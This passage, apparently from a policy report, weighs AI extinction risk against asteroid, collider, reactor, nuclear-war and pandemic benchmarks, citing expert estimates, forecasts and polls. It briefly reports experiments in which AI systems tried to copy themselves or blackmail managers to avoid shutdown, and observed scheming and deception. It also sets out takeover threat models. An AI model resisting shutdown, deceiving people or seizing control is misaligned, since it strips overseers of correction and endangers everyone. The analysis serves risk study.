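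Experts do make mistakes of this kind. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb produced 15 Mt instead of the expected 4 to 8, because its designers had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. In 2005, five years after RHIC began running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in its safety case. Observers can exist only on planets that have survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected for this using a model of when planets form, and still concluded that the risk from colliders was below 10^-12 a year.

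Ord and colleagues praise the layered arguments that black holes made at the LHC would pose no danger. If black holes did not evaporate as expected, most of those made by cosmic rays would be electrically charged and would stop inside the Earth, so the Earth's survival would show they were harmless. If they lost their charge, the evidence from dense stars would still apply. Relying on several arguments is much safer than relying on one, provided the same mistake would not undermine them all.

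Ord and colleagues still thought CERN's report should not be the final word. Even if the limit were as high as 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of disaster if it was wrong would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no good reason to assume a figure that low. Their view seems too pessimistic, since most mistakes in a safety argument would not turn a harmless collision into a deadly one. But CERN's physicists had not estimated the chance of disaster if their argument was wrong, and Ord and colleagues wanted people from outside physics to help estimate it.

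## AI extinction risk measured against the asteroid rate

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, wants AI developers to meet a limit much like the asteroid test for colliders. Lawyers questioned him on 2 December 2025, before the trial over Elon Musk's claim that OpenAI had deceived him about becoming a for-profit company. They asked whether any scientifically reliable method could put a percentage on the risk of extinction from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in all areas. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes Russell as saying the risk would have to be shown to be no worse than "the background risk that we face from asteroids and so on". He thought the human race would accept a risk of about 1 in 100 million a year, and that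 nothing AI executives or other experts say suggests the actual risk is close to that low.

The limit equals the 1980 estimate of one ten-kilometre impact every 100 million years. At the newer rate of one every 250 to 500 million years, it would be 2.5 to 5 times stricter. Kent's version, which allows for some people surviving the impact, is ten times stricter. Including other natural risks, as the words "and so on" suggest, would loosen the limit. Toby Ord has estimated that supervolcanoes threaten humanity's future about a hundred times as much as asteroids and comets do, which would put the natural background risk nearer one in a million a year.

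Russell is giving his own judgement of how much risk the human race would accept. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic that September, when millions of people learned that AI researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. But alarm at 10% doesn't show that people would reject any risk above one in 100 million.

### The comparison with nuclear reactors

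Russell reaches a similar figure by comparing extinction with a nuclear meltdown. He told Whitworth in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* that if the acceptable chance of a meltdown is one in ten million a year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Koch reports in *Germansplaining* that in Munich in January 2026 Russell started from a meltdown risk of one in a million and again arrived at one in 100 million.

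Both starting points are stricter than the rule for American reactors. *Affirmative safety* (2024) gives the regulator's requirement as core damage less than once in 10,000 years. A damaged core can stay inside its containment building, so this may not be exactly what Russell means by a meltdown. But cores have melted in at least three accidents at the world's power reactors over roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or about once in 7,000 reactor-years. If Russell had started from the regulator's figure and made the extinction limit stricter by the same factor of 10 to 100 that he used in the interview, the limit would have been one in 100,000 to one in a million a year.

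That step from meltdown to extinction is hard to defend because it is far too small. If a meltdown killed 8,000 people, extinction would kill a million times as many, so a limit with the same expected deaths would have to be a million times stricter. Even starting from the American regulator's figure, that gives one in ten billion a year, a hundred times stricter than Russell's limit of one in 100 million. The reactor comparison therefore makes Russell's limit look lenient and doesn't establish it.

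Aviation gives a similar result. Russell compares AGI to an aeroplane that takes off with the whole world on board and never lands. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) cites an American rule that failures preventing safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. A year has about 8,800 hours, so an aeroplane that flew all year at that failure rate would have about a one in 114,000 chance of such a failure. Russell's limit is nearly 900 times stricter, but the rule was written for aeroplanes that carry a few hundred people.

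### Estimates of AI risk as yearly rates

Most of the best-known estimates of AI risk don't specify a time period. Whitworth reports estimates of 25% from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, 20% from Musk and 10% from Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. (PC Gamer's extract from the testimony attributes the 25% to the economist Daron Acemoglu.) In an older survey of 738 AI experts, cited in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)".

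Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI models on human feedback, had just joined OpenAI's board when he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. A week later he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly above 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He was speaking as a private citizen. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that his view changed partly because AI systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month.

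If the total probability over T years is p, and the risk is the same every year, the yearly rate is

h = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/T)

The table applies this to each estimate. Where the estimate has no period, it shows the result for a century and for ten years.

| Estimate | Period | Yearly rate | Multiple of Russell's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey median, 5% | None given | 0.05–0.5% | 50,000–500,000 |
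| Pichai, 10% | None given | 0.1–1% | 100,000–1 million |
| Musk, 20% | None given | 0.2–2.2% | 220,000–2.2 million |
| Amodei, 25% | None given | 0.3–2.8% | 290,000–2.8 million |
| Christiano, 10% | One year | 10% | 10 million |
| Christiano, 50% at full speed | Three years | 21% | 21 million |

The missing time periods hardly affect the conclusion, since even the lowest figure is 50,000 times the limit. But they explain why Russell has given such different multiples. He told Whitworth that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous", which is correct if a 10% risk is spread over a century and compared with his two limits. In Munich he said the multiple was ten million, which is correct only if the 10% is the risk in a single year.

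A constant yearly rate also describes AI risk poorly, because the risk would probably be concentrated around the time developers first build systems they can't control. Comparing total risk avoids this problem. A 10% chance of extinction from AI, regardless of when it occurs, equals the total risk from about 10.5 million years of asteroid impacts at one in 100 million a year. That is about ten times as long as a typical mammal species lasts.

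These estimates don't all concern extinction. Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots" and people can no longer stop them. He thinks many people would probably die, but not necessarily everyone. If only one takeover in a hundred led to extinction, a 10% yearly risk of takeover would still mean an extinction risk 100,000 times Russell's limit. The limit also leaves out the other 99 takeovers, in which humanity survives but permanently loses control of its future.

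### Counted asteroids and guessed probabilities

Estimates of how often ten-kilometre asteroids hit the Earth are based on counts and differ by a factor of about five, whereas estimates of AI risk are judgements. Russell admitted in his testimony that he couldn't say where the widely quoted AI estimates come from.

That admission mattered in court. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), a judge of the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted Russell as an expert and allowed his opinions on AI's power, its risks and the incentives to build it. But she barred his opinion that the risks could become catastrophic if nobody addressed them, because it relied on other people's extinction probabilities, which he did not adopt as his own. She held that an expert can't simply pass on such claims. The order did not consider what level of risk would be acceptable.

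Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tried to estimate the risk from counted cases instead of intuition. One set of cases, species that died out after a far more capable species arrived, suggested a risk of about 7% over 50 years. Another, known threats to humanity such as asteroids and supernovae, suggested about 0.005%. Different ways of combining all the sets put the chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. The highest figure is about 1,700 times the lowest, so the estimate depends mostly on what one thinks AGI resembles. Even the lowest, spread over 50 years, is two in a million a year, or 200 times Russell's limit.

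Even someone who distrusts all these numbers would struggle to put the risk below the limit. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the experts who say 10% per century are right, and a 99% chance that there is no risk at all. The average risk is then about one in 100,000 a year, which is a thousand times the limit. To bring it down to the limit, the chance that the experts are right would have to be less than about one in 100,000.

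This kind of averaging could be used to reject almost any invention if every frightening story were given weight, so it should include only disasters that could plausibly happen. The evidence for a plausible route to disaster is stronger for AI than it was for the colliders. Russell points to experiments in which AI systems, given a reason to misbehave, tried to copy themselves or blackmail managers to avoid being switched off. Physicists could also point to billions of years of harmless cosmic-ray collisions, but there is no such natural record for AI.

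Russell's main answer is that critics of a technology shouldn't have to estimate its risk. In his *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) to a US Senate forum, he argued that developers should have to demonstrate safety to regulators before release, as makers of reactors, aircraft and medicines do. Under that rule, not knowing a system's risk is a reason not to release it.

### Benefits and other dangers

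Unlike an asteroid, AGI might bring very large benefits. About 60 million people die each year. If AGI prevented half of those deaths, it would save 30 million lives a year, equal to the expected deaths from an extinction risk of nearly 0.4% a year. Counting only people now alive, a 10% extinction risk spread over a century could therefore be worth accepting, even though it would exceed Russell's limit.

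Russell has offered two replies. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), he argued that there will be no benefits if developers fail to control the risks. His example was nuclear power, which from 1991 to 2010 added capacity at about a tenth of its rate just before Chernobyl. He also told Handelsblatt (2026) that many of the promised benefits don't require AGI, citing the specialised protein-folding models recognised with a Nobel Prize in 2024. These are good reasons to prefer safer kinds of AI, but they don't settle how much risk would be justified for a benefit that only AGI could provide.

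AGI might also protect people from other disasters. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* lists Ord's estimates of extinction risk over the next hundred years, including about 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. If AGI removed all three dangers, which total about 3.5%, humanity's chance of surviving the century would improve as long as AGI's own risk was below that figure. Russell's limit is one in a million over a century, about 35,000 times lower. An AI system that reliably reduced other extinction risks could therefore fail his standard and still make people safer.

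A 10% risk would fail even this much looser test. The benefits would also still be available if developers waited. On Ord's figures, ten more years of exposure to the three dangers carries a risk of about 0.36%, so a ten-year delay would improve the odds of survival if it cut the risk from AGI by more than 0.36 percentage points. For anyone who puts that risk at 10%, this is a better argument for caution than the asteroid rate, because it includes the dangers AGI might prevent.

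### Whether anyone could meet the standard

Russell says AI companies answer that nobody should impose a requirement on risk because they don't know how to comply with one. In Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), he replies that this argument "wouldn't go down too well" for power stations, medicines, buildings or aeroplanes. He imagines an airline industry that breeds giant birds to carry passengers. The birds keep eating people or dropping them in the sea, and the companies tell the regulator that they can't guarantee anything because they don't know how the birds work.

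The comparison is a reason to refuse the companies' demand for an exemption, but it does not solve the practical difficulty of estimating the risk. Engineers can test an aircraft part thousands of times and add up the failure rates. Russell concedes that nobody yet understands large AI models well enough to do the same. Malicious users also search for the models' weaknesses.

A good safety record would not be enough to show that the risk is as low as one in 100 million. For past inventions that once looked threatening, Freitas-Groff used a standard statistical assumption under which, after n such inventions and no extinctions, the estimated risk from the next one is 0.5/(n + 1). That estimate would fall to one in 100 million only after about 50 million harmless inventions. A theoretical proof of safety would also have to be extremely reliable. If it had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong,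 the yearly chance of extinction given a wrong proof would have to be below 1 in 10,000 to keep the overall risk below one in 100 million.

In practice, the standard would ban AGI built with current methods. Russell seems content with that. He told Handelsblatt that the acceptable level of extinction risk is presumably "zero", and suggests that developers may have to stop training giant models whose workings they don't understand. In the meantime, he wants proof that a system won't cross certain red lines, such as copying itself or breaking into other computers. He calls such rules necessary but not sufficient.

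*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that nuclear engineers decided how safe is safe enough, but that AI governance has skipped this step and followed the logic of an arms race instead. Russell's number is at least an attempt to set such a threshold, and a regulator could start with a looser one.

In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark proposed that AI companies calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligent system before they build one, as Compton reportedly did for the first atomic bomb. The proposal sets no limit on that probability, but it would give the public a figure to compare with one. Companies would also have to state assumptions that others could check. But Compton's number may have been a guess, and a separate calculation reassured the physicists. Until there is a comparable theory of AI systems, a company's figure would be closer to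 Compton's number than to that calculation.

### An asteroid already on its way

Russell has also used asteroids to argue for early preparation, with the political scientist Allan Dafoe and on his own. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2019, Russell asked whether people who had detected a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069 would wait until 2068 to start work on a solution. This asteroid is certain to hit unless someone prevents it, so the analogy doesn't address how small a risk must be to be acceptable.

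The asteroid analogy works well as a reply to Ng. When nobody knows how long a solution will take, a distant deadline is no reason to wait, and starting late can make the problem much harder. Deflecting an asteroid with 75 days left, for example, takes a hundred times the push needed with 20 years left. The objection that superintelligence is too far off is also much weaker now. Christiano thinks there is perhaps a one in three chance that it arrives within a year unless the industry slows down.

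Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path and date of arrival, but people still disagree about when superintelligence will come and whether it will be dangerous. NASA could also practise deflecting a harmless asteroid, confident that the same physics would apply to a dangerous one, whereas safety methods that work on today's AI models may fail on much more capable ones.

The biggest flaw in the asteroid analogy is that an asteroid is an external danger that keeps coming whatever people do, whereas AI developers can slow down. Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which he thinks would take at least months and possibly a year.

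## AI placed beside nuclear war and pandemics

The most widely quoted comparison between AI and other catastrophes does not mention asteroids. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. It called for reducing that risk to become a global priority, and placed AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Fortune (2023) counted more than 300 signatories that day. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included Stuart Russell, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. Professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology also signed. No leader of Meta had signed at that point.

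The sentence sets a priority without claiming that an AI disaster is as likely as a nuclear war or would be as bad. The headline of the press release went further, describing the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War". Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, gave other reasons for the comparison. He wanted people to discuss AI the way nuclear scientists had discussed the atomic bomb before anyone built one. He also said that countries had successfully cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and should put the same effort into AI.

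DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that the center wrote in a preamble that it hoped to "open up discussion". Because the statement was a single sentence that gave no reasons, people could sign it for very different reasons. Hendrycks said in ABC's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are", but the statement leaves the stakes unclear.

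### Extinction compared with disasters that leave survivors

The statement places extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, which most analysts expect some people to survive. Even if it produced 150 Tg of soot, the 4,400-weapon war would leave enough food for more than a billion people. Covid-19 killed well under 1% of the world's population. A like-for-like comparison would be between extinction from AI and extinction from nuclear war, or between an AI disaster of any size and a nuclear war of any size.

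Mandel (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, reports a forecasting tournament in which the estimated risk of extinction by 2100 was just over five times as high for AI as for nuclear weapons. The median estimate from people with strong forecasting records was 0.38% for AI and 0.074% for nuclear weapons. AI specialists gave 3% for AI, and nuclear specialists gave 0.55% for nuclear weapons.

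When the forecasting site Metaculus asked about global catastrophes instead, the difference between AI and nuclear war was much smaller. In July 2023 its users estimated that if such a catastrophe occurred, there was a 41% chance that AI would be the cause and a 33% chance that nuclear war would be. Different people answered the two sets of questions, and all these forecasts predate three years of rapid progress in AI. Still, the forecasts fit the view that nuclear war is nearly as likely as AI to kill a large share of humanity but much less likely to kill everyone.

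### Two opposite readings

Within days of signing a group statement that compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war, the computer-security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023) that he didn't think AI could cause human extinction. He put all three dangers "in the same bucket", and thought people should take AI seriously without panicking. Spending as much effort on AI as on future pandemics seemed to him very little to ask. He had focused on the comparison when he signed, but after newspapers reported that experts were warning of extinction, he decided that he should have focused on that word instead, and that he should stop signing group statements.

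Two months before the statement, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligent AI for more than 20 years, had argued in Time that preventing extinction from AI should rank above preventing a full nuclear exchange. He called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wrote that countries that joined the ban should be ready to destroy a rogue data centre from the air, and that nuclear powers among them should accept some risk of nuclear war if that was needed to reduce the number of large training runs.

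Schneier and Yudkowsky disagree about whether anyone would be left to recover from an AI disaster. The philosopher Derek Parfit, in an example that the website Globaia retells, contrasted a nuclear war whose few survivors eventually rebuild civilisation with one that kills everyone. Nuclear war would be by far the lesser disaster if it left survivors who recovered and AI left nobody alive, but the two would belong in the same category if both left survivors.

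Suppose a policy lowers the chance of extinction from AI by d and raises the chance of nuclear war by q. If W is the loss from the war and X is the loss from extinction, the policy is worthwhile when

q/d < X/W

If we count only people now alive, the ratio of the harm from extinction to the harm from nuclear war (X/W) is small. If the war leaves four in five people without food and they all die, the ratio is 1.25, so each percentage point of extinction risk that the policy removes justifies at most 1.25 points of added nuclear risk. If the smoke stays low and the war kills only 4.5% of people, the limit is about 22 points.

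Counting future generations makes the ratio much larger, because survivors of a war could have descendants for millions of years. But if there is a probability r that humanity never recovers from the war, and permanent collapse is as bad as extinction, then W is at least rX and the ratio can't exceed 1/r. This limit is 100 if r is 1%, and 10 if r is 10%.

So even someone who cares deeply about future generations can't treat nuclear war as a minor harm. Yudkowsky's ranking also depends on the policy working. Bombing one data centre might only lead developers to hide the next one. In that case d would be close to zero, and almost no added risk of war would be worth accepting.

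### Urgency, disbelief and nuclear winter

In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published the day the statement appeared, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) objected that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. They wrote that the world was still in a pandemic and that Russia's war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat. They thought most signatories expected runaway AI only after a scientific advance that nobody could predict. They argued that company leaders who believed current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should shut their data centres at once.

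The argument about urgency from Lazar and colleagues is much weaker now, because it relied on the danger being remote and Christiano's estimates of takeover risk cover the next one to three years. A distant danger can also need early work, as Russell argued with his example of an asteroid due in 2069. But Lazar and colleagues' challenge to company leaders has become harder to answer. A leader who expects a serious chance of disaster and keeps building has to argue that stopping alone would only let someone less careful take the lead, which is the usual justification for continuing an arms race.

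Lazar and colleagues also expected people to do harm by misusing AI long before a rogue system could, and warned that the industry leaders calling for regulation might use it to strengthen their own power. Many Americans seem to share these concerns. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents. The poll also found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

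A week after the statement, Andrew Ng (2023) wrote in *Existential Risk?* that he couldn't see how AI could cause extinction. He accepted that AI could be biased, displace workers and concentrate power. He also cited the investor Marc Andreessen's argument that new inventions regularly set off moral panics, such as fears that lifts would cause brain fever and that recorded sound would harm babies. But because he respected some of the signatories, he promised to keep an open mind and talk to people who disagreed with him.

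A list of false alarms proves little, because it leaves out the alarms that turned out to be justified. Some of the physicists who built the atomic bomb warned of a nuclear arms race, and they were right. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many had great skill in machine learning but limited exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. Unfamiliarity may therefore also explain some of the disbelief in AI risk. But the people who know those ideas best may have studied them because they already found them convincing.

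In CISAC's *Today's AI Threat*, published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in February 2024, Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack argue that AI resembles nuclear winter more than nuclear war. The image of nuclear war as sudden, total destruction dates from the early Cold War, and they think it encouraged all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race more dangerous. A nuclear winter would spread harm through the climate and food supply in complex, uncertain ways. They think AI is already disrupting societies in a similar way, through disinformation, political polarisation and faked media.

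Their description of nuclear danger agrees with the research on famine, in which lost harvests kill far more people than explosions do in the worst cases. The comparison doesn't make AI less frightening, since nuclear winter is the deadliest part of a nuclear war. It fits disinformation better than a takeover, because soot falls out of the stratosphere within about ten years whatever people do, whereas AI systems that had taken control might prevent any recovery.

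### Whether AI could kill everyone

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that worked on nuclear strategy during the Cold War, took up Ng's question with an engineer and a mathematician. He describes their 2025 study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They asked whether AI could kill everyone by using nuclear weapons, diseases or changes to the climate, not whether it would try, and they didn't count a collapse that left survivors.

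They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it set off the world's 12,000-plus warheads over the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less soot than the K–Pg impact. The figures for the 4,400-weapon war support this, because at the same amount of soot per weapon, 12,000 warheads would produce about 410 Tg, compared with at least 15,000 Tg from the K–Pg impact. Photosynthesis would probably stop between 2,600 and 5,000 Tg.

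Diseases worried the team more. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people might not cause extinction, since Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. But the team judged that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it infected. AI would then have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. The team couldn't tell whether this was a likely route to extinction, but didn't rule it out.

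Ordinary global warming would leave some habitable land, if only near the poles, but a few hundred million tonnes of much more powerful greenhouse gases, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study as calling this "a true extinction threat" that might disprove the team's hypothesis, though the team wasn't sure what part AI would play. The methods could also be combined, since a disease would not need to be as deadly if nuclear weapons then hit the places where survivors had gathered.

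The team concluded that extinction was not plausible in any of these scenarios unless someone or something was deliberately trying to cause it. An AI would need to have that aim, control key physical systems, be able to persuade or deceive people, and keep running after the people who maintained it were dead. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build such an AI, perhaps without meaning to. He still opposes halting development, because people would give up large benefits to avoid a very uncertain catastrophe. He recommends work on AI safety, fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases and better monitoring for pandemics. He notes that the safety work would also reduce lesser harms from AI.

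These results suggest that pandemics were a good comparison for AI in the 2023 statement and nuclear war was a poor one. The team couldn't dismiss an engineered pandemic as a route to extinction, and nuclear war was the only method it did dismiss.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on extinction risks, replied that a superintelligent system would have no reason to limit itself to methods that three researchers had thought of. It also argued that AI wouldn't need to kill everyone to take control. In 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one in 8,000 of the country's population. The group argued that once AI was in control, it could cause extinction by any method and over any length of time.

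This is a good reason not to be reassured by the RAND study. An AI that kills people quickly would find it very hard to keep itself running without them, but much less so if it had decades to build replacements. The reply doesn't show that a takeover is feasible, though, and the Rotterdam example makes it look easier than it might be. A German army had already invaded the Netherlands, so the bombing was only part of the pressure to surrender. Allied armies freed the country five years later, but nobody could count on an outside rescuer after a worldwide AI takeover.

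### How the public ranks these dangers

In April 2023 YouGov asked 1,000 Americans about nine possible causes of human extinction, five of which appear in the table. The likelihood figures for pandemics, climate change and asteroids come from 98 Rock's *1000 people were asked what will end humanity. Heres the breakdown* (2023).

| Cause | At least somewhat concerned | At least somewhat likely |
|---|---|---|
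| Nuclear weapons | 66% | 70% |
| Pandemic | 53% | 56% |
| Climate change | 52% | 53% |
| AI | 46% | 44% |
| Asteroid impact | 37% | 50% |

The public rated nuclear weapons well above AI as an extinction risk, while the forecasters Mandel cites rated AI well above nuclear weapons. Many people may assume that a nuclear war would end humanity. Half of the Americans surveyed also thought an asteroid was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. 80,000 Hours' *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* (2023) rates extinction by asteroid as even less likely than extinction by climate change, which it already rates as improbable.

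The answers aren't consistent enough to treat as estimates of probability. Only 43% of the Americans said they were concerned about human extinction in general, but 66% were concerned about extinction by nuclear weapons, which is one way it could happen. Mentioning a cause seems to make people more worried about it. In Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), where respondents gave the three most likely causes of extinction in the next century without seeing a list, 58% named climate change, 42% nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics and only 9% AI.

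News also affects the ranking. YouGov found that after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the share of Britons who thought nuclear war was one of the most likely ways for humanity to end rose from 43% to 61%, while the figures for other causes hardly changed.

Concern about AI has grown since 2023, but not in every group. The share of American liberals worried that AI could end humanity rose from 42% to 61%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Among conservatives it barely changed, from 45% to 44%. In September 2026, 73% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

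Americans still worry a great deal about war. *Nearly half of Americans fear nuclear war within next decade* (Yeni Şafak, 2025) reports a November 2025 survey in which 46% thought the United States was likely to be in a nuclear war within ten years. *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that AI's effect on politics ranked third in Chapman University's latest annual survey of fears, behind corrupt officials and American involvement in another world war.

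Someone who fears nuclear war more than AI can also support the 2023 statement, since it calls only for AI to have priority alongside other dangers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites polls that used the statement's exact wording, in which 70% of American voters agreed in July 2023 but only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did the following year.

### What each comparison suggests for policy

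Governments create the danger of nuclear war and can reduce it by agreement, so comparing AI with nuclear war suggests controlling AI through treaties and inspection. Yudkowsky's proposed ban closely follows this approach. Governments would track every advanced AI chip sold and limit the computing power anyone could use to train a model, lowering the limit as training methods improved. Chips suit this kind of control because, like enriched uranium, they are physical objects that are hard to make and that inspectors can count.

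A finished AI model is harder to control than a warhead, because anyone who obtains the file can copy it. AI also has many peaceful uses, so inspectors would have to separate dangerous systems from useful ones, much as they do when they check that a civilian nuclear programme isn't making weapons. Nuclear diplomacy has itself had uneven success. New START expired in February 2026, when the United States and Russia still had thousands of warheads each.

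Deterrence applies less well to AI than inspection does. It works between governments that control their own weapons and fear retaliation. An AI system that had escaped its developers' control might have nothing a government could threaten, and threats do little to stop a developer from losing control by accident. A government could threaten to bomb a rival's data centres before an AI system escaped, but carrying out the threat might start the nuclear war that deterrence is meant to prevent.

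Comparing AI with an asteroid suggests that countries should respond to it with detection and shared effort. No country gains from an asteroid impact, so none has a reason to hide one that is approaching, and astronomers everywhere can check each other's measurements. The equivalents for AI would be tests for dangerous abilities, prompt warnings to other countries when something goes wrong, and safety research that every developer could use. Rival governments could probably agree on these more easily than on a ban.

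Companies and governments expect to gain from AI, so they have reasons to hide bad results and keep building it. Danger is also harder to detect in a system that may mislead the people studying it, and Vermeer notes that developers have already observed AI systems capable of scheming and deception. Lazar and colleagues point out that people can collectively control the future of AI, perhaps more than they can control pandemics or nuclear war. The asteroid comparison obscures this by suggesting that the danger will arrive whether or not anyone builds AI.

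Some campaigners now treat AI and nuclear weapons as a single problem. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026) reports that more than a dozen Nobel laureates signed the Rome Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons on 16 July 2026. At a Vatican meeting, laureates, other scientists and religious leaders warned that the "AI-nuke nexus" was rapidly eroding human control over decisions about humanity's survival. They urged governments to halt the AI and nuclear arms races.

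Their warning, unlike the 2023 statement, concerns AI as a cause of nuclear war. AI could make such a war more likely even if it could never threaten humanity by itself. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI is unlikely to start a nuclear war soon but is making people more likely to start one. In 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists set its symbolic Doomsday Clock to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been, partly because of AI's growing role in nuclear decisions.

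If AI helps to cause a nuclear war, the deaths belong in estimates of both risks, and anyone who adds the two estimates has to avoid counting those deaths twice. Because the risks overlap, some policies would reduce both. Keeping people in charge of launch decisions would make an AI-assisted war less likely, and having fewer warheads would limit the damage however the war began.

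## One imaginary technology judged against each catastrophe

Nobody knows the odds of a disaster from AI, so an imaginary technology with fixed odds shows more clearly how the choice of benchmark changes the verdict on a technology. Suppose that each year this technology has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 10% of the world's 8.2 billion people and a 1 in 10 million chance of killing everyone. The 10% disaster would kill 820 million people, which at those odds means 82,000 expected deaths a year. Extinction would kill ten times as many people but is a thousand times less likely, so it adds only 820 expected deaths a year.

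The 10% disaster therefore accounts for 99% of the expected deaths, and someone who looked only at expected deaths would spend almost the whole safety budget on preventing it. The comparisons below give annual probabilities in chances per million, which are 100 for the 10% disaster and 0.1 for extinction.

### Estimates of the chance of nuclear war

The best match for the 10% disaster is a nuclear war that kills at least as many people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which is also the source of the extinction forecasts that Mandel reported. From June to October 2022, 80 experts in various fields and 89 "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, worked in teams and tried to persuade each other. One question was whether nuclear weapons would kill more than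 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median superforecaster gave this a 4% chance by 2100, and the median nuclear specialist gave it 8%, though only 13 nuclear specialists answered.

Forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before. Most in the tournament put that rate at zero, because the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed nowhere near 10% of humanity. Others counted every hostile use of a nuclear weapon, which gave one or two cases in 77 years. One team found that this choice could change the answer by a factor of ten or more. Some forecasters used the "rule of three", by which something that has not happened in n years probably has a yearly chance below 3/n. For 77 years that limit is 3.9% a year, nearly 80 times the superforecasters' eventual figure, so they must have based most of their confidence on something other than this rule.

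Some forecasters listed the false alarms and crises of the Cold War and guessed how close each had come to war. They also had to judge how many people a war would kill. Even the 4,400-weapon war would directly kill only about 4.5% of humanity, so reaching 10% depends largely on famine. The specialists' median probability was twice the superforecasters' for a nuclear war that kills 10% of people, but more than seven times theirs for one that causes extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the two groups may have disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war.

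A later survey, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), asked 110 nuclear specialists and 41 superforecasters about a smaller disaster: the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The specialists' median was 5% and the superforecasters' was 1%. That 1% is about 0.05% a year, the same rate the 2022 superforecasters gave for a disaster with 80 times as many deaths. Every war that kills 800 million people also kills 10 million, so the smaller disaster should be clearly more likely. The two groups of superforecasters answered at different times and about different periods, but the match is still a reason not to read much into differences of a factor of two or three.

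In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of extinction or permanent collapse from nuclear war over the next century at 1 in 1,000. This is his own judgement, and he warned that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. The Forecasting Research Institute lists it alongside a 2015 estimate by Pamlin and Armstrong, who gave a 0.005% chance of an "infinite impact" by 2115.

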